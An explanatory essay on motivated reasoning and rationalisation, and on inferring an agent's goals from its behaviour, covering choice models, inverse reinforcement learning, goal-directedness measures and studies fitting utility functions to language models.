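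The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. In her account, they search their memory for supporting facts and rules of inference, and accept the conclusion only if they find enough support. They believe they are being objective because they do not notice that a different wish would have led them to search for different facts.

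In one of the experiments behind this claim, researchers told some students that extraverts do better in life and told others that introverts do. The students then described themselves as having more of the favoured trait and recalled examples of it more readily. But introverts who heard that extraversion was an advantage only came to see themselves as less introverted, not as extraverts, because they remembered too many times when they had acted like introverts.

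Kunda's constraint means that a shared goal somewhat limits what even people who are not reasoning honestly can justify. If people could believe anything they liked, they could justify any option that was not strictly dominated. Since they must first find a seemingly reasonable case for their beliefs, they can defend fewer options. Few people could find support for the belief about shipping that would justify the jewelled laptop. A president who claims to serve the good of the country can defend staying in office much more easily, because that goal is much vaguer.

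But a case can seem reasonable without being sound, and people may fail to think of a sound one. What seems reasonable also depends on the audience, so an argument that passes at a party rally may fail in court. Kunda's claim therefore predicts that precise facts and sceptical listeners will reduce the number of policies people can defend, but it can't be used to identify those policies in advance.

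### Choosing among the options one can defend

The economists Vadim Cherepanov, Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni built a formal model of this behaviour in *Rationalization* (2013). Each person has a private preference among the options and a set of rationales, which are arguments for ranking some options above others. An option on a menu is defensible if at least one rationale ranks it above everything else on that menu. The person chooses the defensible option they privately like best.

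Suppose a mayor can pay for only one project to help poor families, either a stadium, a clinic or a bus line. The mayor privately likes the stadium best, then the clinic, then the bus line, but needs a public argument. The clinic is best for health, followed by the stadium, because people can exercise there, and then the bus line. The bus line is best for jobs, because it takes people to work, followed by the stadium and then the clinic.

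| Options on the menu | Best for health | Best for jobs | Mayor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium and clinic | clinic | stadium | stadium |
| Stadium and bus line | stadium | bus line | stadium |
| Clinic and bus line | clinic | bus line | clinic |
| All three | clinic | bus line | clinic |

The mayor chooses the stadium when only one rival project is on the agenda, but cannot defend it when both are, because it is then not the best option under either argument. No single ranking of the projects fits these choices. A mayoral ally who wants the stadium therefore has a reason to keep the bus line off the agenda, even though the bus line would not be built either way.

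The choices also reveal what the mayor privately wants. The mayor could defend the clinic against two rivals, one of which was the stadium, and the same argument would have worked against the stadium alone. Since the mayor chose the stadium when the clinic was the only other option, the mayor must have preferred the stadium.

If every argument ranks all three projects, some patterns of choice are impossible. For example, the mayor cannot choose the bus line from all three but choose the stadium over it in one pair and the clinic over it in the other. If the mayor chose the bus line from all three, some argument ranks it first, and that argument also supports it in both pairs. So if the mayor rejects it in the pairs, the mayor must prefer both the stadium and the clinic to it. But then no argument can rank either of those first, or the mayor would have chosen one of them from all three. Every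 argument must therefore rank the bus line first, which leaves no argument for rejecting it in either pair.

When a person chooses from three options and from each pair of them, 24 patterns of choice are possible, and a single ranking fits only six. The mayor's model fits 18. It excludes the six in which the option chosen from the full menu loses to each of the others in a pair. In the model of multiple rankings by Kalai and colleagues, two rankings fit all 24 because the person may switch between them from one menu to the next for no reason. The mayor may also switch arguments, but only to serve one private preference, which excludes the six patterns that the mayor's model can't fit.

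An observer who knows which arguments are available can exclude much more. If health and jobs are the only two arguments that the public will accept as ways of helping poor families, only six patterns remain, one for each possible private preference. The mayor doesn't choose the stadium from the full menu in any of them, so the goal rules out a policy even for a mayor who doesn't care about it. But if the mayor can add a third argument that ranks the stadium first, such as civic pride, the observer can no longer exclude that choice.

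The model becomes more permissive if a rationale can compare some options and leave out others. An argument for the stadium over the bus line, for example, might have nothing to do with clinics. With three options, all 24 patterns are then possible, so an observer needs a fourth option to find a contradiction. Suppose the fourth is a library. If the mayor chooses the clinic over the stadium, and also chooses the clinic from all four projects, the mayor cannot choose the stadium from a menu of stadium, clinic and bus line. The clinic is defensible on that menu because it was defensible on the larger one, so choosing the stadium would reveal a preference for it over the clinic. But an argument that defends the stadium on that menu would also defend it against the clinic alone, where the mayor's choice of the clinic would reveal the opposite preference.

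In both versions of the model, adding an option can make the others harder to defend but never easier. Research on decoys suggests that real justification can work differently. Suppose a tenant is choosing between a flat ten minutes from work for $1,200 a month and one 30 minutes away for $900. An agent adds a flat 15 minutes away for $1,250, which is worse than the first in both respects. Decoys like this make people more likely to choose the option that clearly beats them. The $900 flat is still the cheapest, so if price remains an acceptable argument, a tenant who switches from it to the $1,200 flat contradicts the model. The decoy has given the tenant a new reason to take the nearer flat.

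*Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* (Connolly, Reb and Kausel, 2013) examines how the need to justify a choice affects the decoy's influence. In an experiment with 62 people, prompting them to think about later regret eliminated that influence, and a second experiment with 242 people gave the same result. Having to account for the choice to others did not reduce the effect and may have strengthened it. Connolly and colleagues suggest that people use different standards for different audiences. A tenant who has to live in the flat may ask whether it is worth the rent, while one who must explain the decision to someone else can point out that it beats the decoy flat on every count. Whoever controls the list of options can therefore influence the choice by changing the list, without disputing the goal or the facts.

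### Why people argue this way

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain the habit by persuasion, as Yudkowsky does in his conjecture about ancestral politics, but they give listeners a larger role. In their theory, human reasoning evolved so that people could produce arguments to convince others and evaluate others' arguments. Speakers benefit from searching only for reasons that support their side, while listeners benefit from being hard to convince, since accepting bad arguments harms them.

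This predicts that people will reason badly alone and much better in a group that disagrees. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, students had to work out which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9 per cent solved the problem alone, compared with 75 per cent of groups. People also judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. In a 2016 study, Mercier and colleagues presented participants' own earlier arguments to them as someone else's. More than half of those who did not notice rejected the arguments, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

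These results support the claim that people are lenient with their own reasons. They are weaker evidence about evolution, because a general reluctance to recheck one's own work would produce the same pattern. They also suggest that motivated justification is more likely to be caught by someone who shares the goal but prefers a different policy. If every council member wants the stadium, the council will probably accept the mayor's first argument for it. A colleague who also wants to help poor families, but would rather have the clinic, has a reason to look for flaws in that argument.

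Fiery Cushman gives a more favourable account of rationalisation in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). People who rationalise act first, then invent beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and then adopt them. Cushman argues that this can be useful even though those beliefs and desires did not cause the act. Habits, instincts and social norms also guide behaviour, and they can contain useful information that a person has never put into words. Inventing reasons for the resulting behaviour can bring that information into conscious reasoning.

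Suppose a walker always takes the long way home, out of a habit formed over several winters of falls on the icy short path, but has forgotten the falls. When a visitor asks about the detour, the walker guesses that the short path must be dangerous. The walker has made up this reason, but it is true, and the walker can now use it to warn the visitor or plan a bicycle route. Cushman compares this process to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from observed behaviour. As with Shah's twitching robot, some function will fit any behaviour. For example, "I like taking exactly these steps" would fit the walker's habit perfectly but be of no use to the walker or the visitor. The inference is therefore useful only if the habit arose for a good reason and the walker considers plausible explanations first.

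In a reply published with Cushman's article, Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel objected that he had defined rationalisation too narrowly and overlooked its costs. They argued that the term, in its usual critical sense, also covers defending a moral or political opinion that one favours for irrelevant reasons, and that rationalisation can stop people from learning from evidence or from one another. In another reply, Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that the process is irrational and self-serving but can still be useful because it protects people from the discomfort of thinking badly of themselves. On that account, the walker would choose the most flattering explanation, which would be true only by luck.

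Cushman responded by distinguishing motivated reasoning from the process he was defending, and accepted that the two have different functions and consequences. His defence therefore covers the mayor only if the mayor likes the stadium because of something relevant to poor families, such as years of watching what sports clubs did for teenagers in the district. The mayor may then be right about the stadium before finding a good argument for it, and a critic who dismissed every reason invented afterwards would lose that knowledge. If the mayor likes the stadium because of a brother's hotel beside the site, the best explanation of the choice contains information about the hotel trade but none about poverty.

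## Telling a working objective from one fitted afterwards

A critic who suspects that the mayor is working for a brother's hotel, and not for poor families, has to infer the mayor's goal from the mayor's actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot settle such a question, because behaviour depends on two unknowns, the goal and the planner. The planner is their name for whatever turns a goal into actions, including the person's habits and mistakes.

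### One policy, three explanations

A walker takes an umbrella when rain is forecast and leaves it at home when dry weather is forecast. The expected values below are based on the starting utilities, a 0.6 probability of rain and a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time.

| Forecast | Take umbrella | Leave umbrella | What the walker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5 | 1.4 | takes it |
| Dry | 5 | 7.3 | leaves it |

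The walker may be perfectly maximising these values, *R*. But a walker with exactly opposite values, −*R*, who always picks the worst action by those values would behave the same way, because −5 is lower than −1.4 and −7.3 is lower than −5. A walker who wants nothing and follows the rule "do as the forecast suggests" would also behave this way.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the walkers, because the first would welcome a better umbrella, the second would be happier without one, and the third doesn't care. More observation will not separate the first two, because a maximiser of *R* and a minimiser of −*R* act identically in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. They add that if an assistant knows only the policy, then whatever it does, its loss under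 some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The first explanation is not much simpler than the others by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, although most people would say it is obviously the simplest. They measure the simplicity of a planner and a reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Any such pair generates the policy, so in a reasonable programming language no pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest one for the policy alone. The fixed-rule explanation is close to this minimum because it adds only a line setting every reward to zero. A maximiser of Shah's function, which copies the policy, is nearly as short, and turning a maximiser of *R* into a minimiser of −*R* adds only two minus signs.

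The explanation that people would accept as correct is probably longer, because it must include where the person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete record of their behaviour already contains the offers, but a description of the planner must also specify how much of each offer was a mistake. People disagree about such judgements, just as they disagree about which of Allais's choices are rational.

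This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct explanation is a single character, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The point about the minus signs is harder to avoid, because it holds however complicated the person is.

One reply is to add assumptions. Many methods for inferring goals assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and otherwise err at random. This assumption excludes the minimiser, but it makes regular errors look like preferences, so a person who keeps putting off the dentist appears to want bad teeth. Other researchers assume particular biases, such as impatience, and estimate their strength together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions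 and accept that they are necessary. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Another reply is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code might find either "call if the cards make a win likely" or "call if Bob's manner makes a win unlikely". This works only if the person knows what the program's variables stand for, and a brain has no labels showing what its states represent.

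### Predicting choices left out of the fit

An observer who assumes that an agent pursues its goals reasonably well can test whether a proposed goal helps to predict what the agent does. The observer fits a utility function to some of the agent's choices and uses it to predict others. The function passes if it predicts them better than a model with no goal in it, such as one that assumes the agent repeats its last choice. A function that only records past choices fails because it predicts nothing about new ones.

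A pass is stronger evidence when the new choices differ more from the old ones. After 50 days of watching the walker, an observer could predict the 51st equally well from the utilities or from the rule about following the forecast. If a new forecaster guessed at random and the walker noticed, the utilities would imply taking an umbrella every day, since taking it is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4, while the rule would imply that the walker keeps following the forecast.

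A correct goal can fail this test if the observer is wrong about the walker's beliefs, for instance by assuming the walker has noticed the new forecaster when they have not. A minimiser of −*R* also passes whenever a maximiser of *R* does.

### Whether the goal is shorter than the behaviour

A goal may predict a thing's behaviour well and still be a needlessly elaborate description of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished the physical stance, which predicts a thing's behaviour from its mechanics, from the intentional stance, which treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, is a vast list of numbers, and "it wants to win" is a much shorter way to predict its play. A thermostat is a borderline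 case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near 20 degrees".

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. The observer starts with a list of devices, which are rules for responding to inputs, and a list of goals. Each item has a prior probability, which can be lower for longer descriptions. Let *M*_g be the average probability that the goals give to the observed behaviour, weighted by these priors, and *M*_d the same average for the devices. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely,

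P(agent) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device bases each move on its last move and what is in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. An explanation's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole path, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring explanation by about 2.7.

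| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent by odds of about 940 to 1. Copying the behaviour into a goal gives no advantage on this measure. A function that listed all 25 moves of the circling path, each in one of four directions, would take 25 × ln 4 = 34.7 nats to describe, nearly twice as many as the device.

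The calculation also penalises changes of goal. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Treating the triangle as a device scored 64.5, where lower is better, and treating it as an agent with a single goal scored 92.1. Treating it as an agent that could switch goals scored only 30.3, even though the model made switches improbable. A theorist who gives the buyer of bread and milk new tastes for every purchase gets no such improvement, because the list of tastes is as long as the list of purchases.

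The verdict depends on which goals and devices the observer lists. "Keep going in circles" was not one of the four goals, and adding it would have made the circling triangle look more like an agent. If the observer counts every possible program as a device, some of those programs will work out the best route to a balloon, so any agent can be redescribed as a device with a fixed extra penalty. This redescription is the fixed-rule explanation again. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that take a long time to compute, but they note that almost everything may then look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty on goals.

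### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement in prediction that comes from supposing that a system pursues a utility function *U* instead of choosing at random. For a policy π,

MEG(π) = max over *m* of E_π[ Σ ( ln *m*(*D* | what the system observes) − ln(1/*k*) ) ],

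where the sum covers every decision *D* and *k* is the number of options at that decision. The candidates *m* are model policies. For each average utility that a system could achieve, they include the most random policy that achieves it. The candidates therefore cover every level of competence, and a clumsy agent can still get a positive score.

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. *U* is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The candidate that predicts the mouse best also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, so

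MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. There is no pass mark, but a higher score is stronger evidence that the mouse is not reaching the cheese by chance.

To compute the score, an observer must be able to try out different policies in the system's surroundings, so a record of past behaviour is not enough. The observer must also specify what *U* may depend on. If *U* may depend only on the positions of objects in a room, the twitching robot that moves nothing scores 0, because a system cannot score for something it does not affect. If *U* may depend on the twitches themselves, the robot gets the maximum score, as does anything else that behaves predictably. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by not allowing *U* to depend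 on the system's own actions.

Even with that restriction, a search for the best-fitting function can find the wrong goal. In a grid world with a cliff, the researchers gradually enlarged the area that counted as the goal. The score of the best policy for that goal fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying to achieve it. But when a computer searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it were pursuing only those.

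Like every other test of behaviour, MEG has trouble distinguishing an objective from its negative. A mouse that always runs away from cheese scores 0.69 on a function that rewards getting it. MacDermott and colleagues say they could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, which would use a normative assumption to choose between the two objectives. They also warn that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if their first steps lead them into different surroundings.

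### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have recently put large language models, AI systems trained on text, through several of these tests. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, using pairs from a list of 500 such as "You receive a pet parrot". They gave each event a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ², so that

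P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the model, the better the utilities predicted its choices, and circular preferences fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The utilities for one model, GPT-4o, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

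Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven newer models. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of the held-out choices on average and never less than 88 per cent. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models four kinds of writing task, including essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared each model's work for an outcome it had ranked highly with its work for one it had ranked low. They preferred the work for the highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the models to try hard improved it in 25 of the 28, so the judges could recognise better writing.

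The fitted utilities predicted further choices of the same kind very well but did not predict effort. A model trained to do its best on every task might have preferences without varying its effort. But the models wrote somewhat worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, so the stakes could affect quality.

Other critics doubt that there is a single ranking to fit. Suppose a model's choices come from one ranking plus random errors that are equally large for every item. If it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that seven models broke this rule more often than sampling error could explain in nearly all the tasks. In dilemmas about a runaway car, one model would sacrifice a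 male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

Breaking the rule does not by itself refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because they let the variances differ. Suppose A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and hardly vary. B then beats C almost always, but A beats B only 63 per cent of the time and C only 75 per cent. The cycle of athlete, executive and old woman is stronger evidence against the model. If those choices really are typical, no set of means can produce them, whatever the variances.

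Chawla and colleagues instead fitted up to five rankings, each governing a share of the choices. Extra rankings can fit almost any record, as Kalai and colleagues showed for menus, so Chawla and colleagues tested theirs on pairs left out of the fit. In most cases the mixture predicted these pairs at least as well as one ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and on questions about radioactive half-lives. One ranking was enough for some models on some tasks. Several rankings also don't have to mean several sets of values. When asked which of two cities had more people, one model put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one, which surely reflects confusion about Denver's population.

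In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences in flights, flats and hotels. The answers were far from what any single utility function could produce. This is a problem for software that estimates a customer's utility from such judgements, though it is little evidence about the models' own preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions that a model's choice probabilities should meet before anyone reads them as stable preferences. For example, a model that is indifferent between two options and has no bias towards the first should give each label a probability of one half.

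*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated the goal and the planner together. Three language models played games in which their own earnings could conflict with a partner's or with the environment. The utility function weighted both players' earnings, the gap between them and the environmental result. The planner had settings for impatience, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last move, random lapses, and how reliably the model chose better actions. A small contribution to the common fund could therefore reflect selfishness or short-sightedness, and the estimates allowed for both. The reliability setting could not go below zero, which excludes the minimiser of −*R* by assumption.

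Models fitted in one game still had some predictive value in the others, which is a harder test than predicting more rounds of the same game. Preferences estimated from 15 choice tests, ten established and five designed for the study, did not consistently predict how the language models played. Abels and colleagues had told the language models what to care about, which allowed a partial check that is rarely possible with people. The inferred weights broadly matched those instructions, with discrepancies that varied between models and games.

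### Swapping the objective

Even without a record of choices to fit, a critic can test an argument from a goal to a policy by changing the goal and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Suppose a mayor says that, of 20 possible projects, the stadium would do most for poor families. The critic asks which project would do most for tourism, and then which would most reduce traffic. If the mayor answers "the stadium" every time, the mayor probably didn't use the stated goal to choose it. People who compare charities call this suspicious convergence.

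If two goals were unrelated, the same project would come first for both only one time in 20. Most goals overlap, but this raises the chance less than one might expect. Tall people tend to be heavy, yet the tallest person in a town is rarely the heaviest, because many others are nearly as tall and differ in build. Suppose careful analysts find one project best for both goals a fifth of the time, while an advocate always reports that it is. If the mayor reports this, a critic who had thought the mayor equally likely to be a careful analyst or an advocate should now put the probability of an advocate at 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83 per cent.

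That figure concerns the mayor, and the stadium may still be the best project. Convergence is unsurprising when there are few options or one is better in every respect. It is also less suspicious when the claim is weaker, such as the claim that a stadium built for tourists would do poor families some good. The laptop principle passes the test easily, because shipping 5,000 machines is the best way to spread laptops and the jewelled laptop is the best way to show off.

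Useful experience, such as years of watching sports clubs, can look like bias, but the order in which people learned things may help to tell them apart. If people who studied local poverty before hearing of the stadium seldom recommend it, while those who heard of the stadium first usually do, an early attachment is probably influencing at least one group.

### Naming the losing policy in advance

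Before commissioning a study, the mayor could also write down which result would favour another project, for example that the bus line is better for poor families if fewer than 200 of the stadium's jobs would go to them. If the study finds 90 and the mayor still wants the stadium, then either helping poor families was not the reason or the statement left out some benefit. The mayor can name that benefit, and the critic can ask for the next statement to include it with a figure.

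Naming a trusted method in advance seems to have reduced bias in the large day-care experiment. But a commitment is useless if the person making it knows that nothing will trigger it. A mayor who promises to drop the stadium if it would employ nobody has given up nothing, so the critic should ask how likely the mayor thinks the unwelcome result is. Vague conditions have a similar problem. If Mugabe had said in February 2017 that his resignation would be good for Zimbabwe "when the people no longer need me", he would have excluded nothing. Losing a vote in his own party would have been a definite condition. Even a definite condition can be incomplete, since a president who had not foreseen that the army would seize control might honestly depart from his statement when it did.
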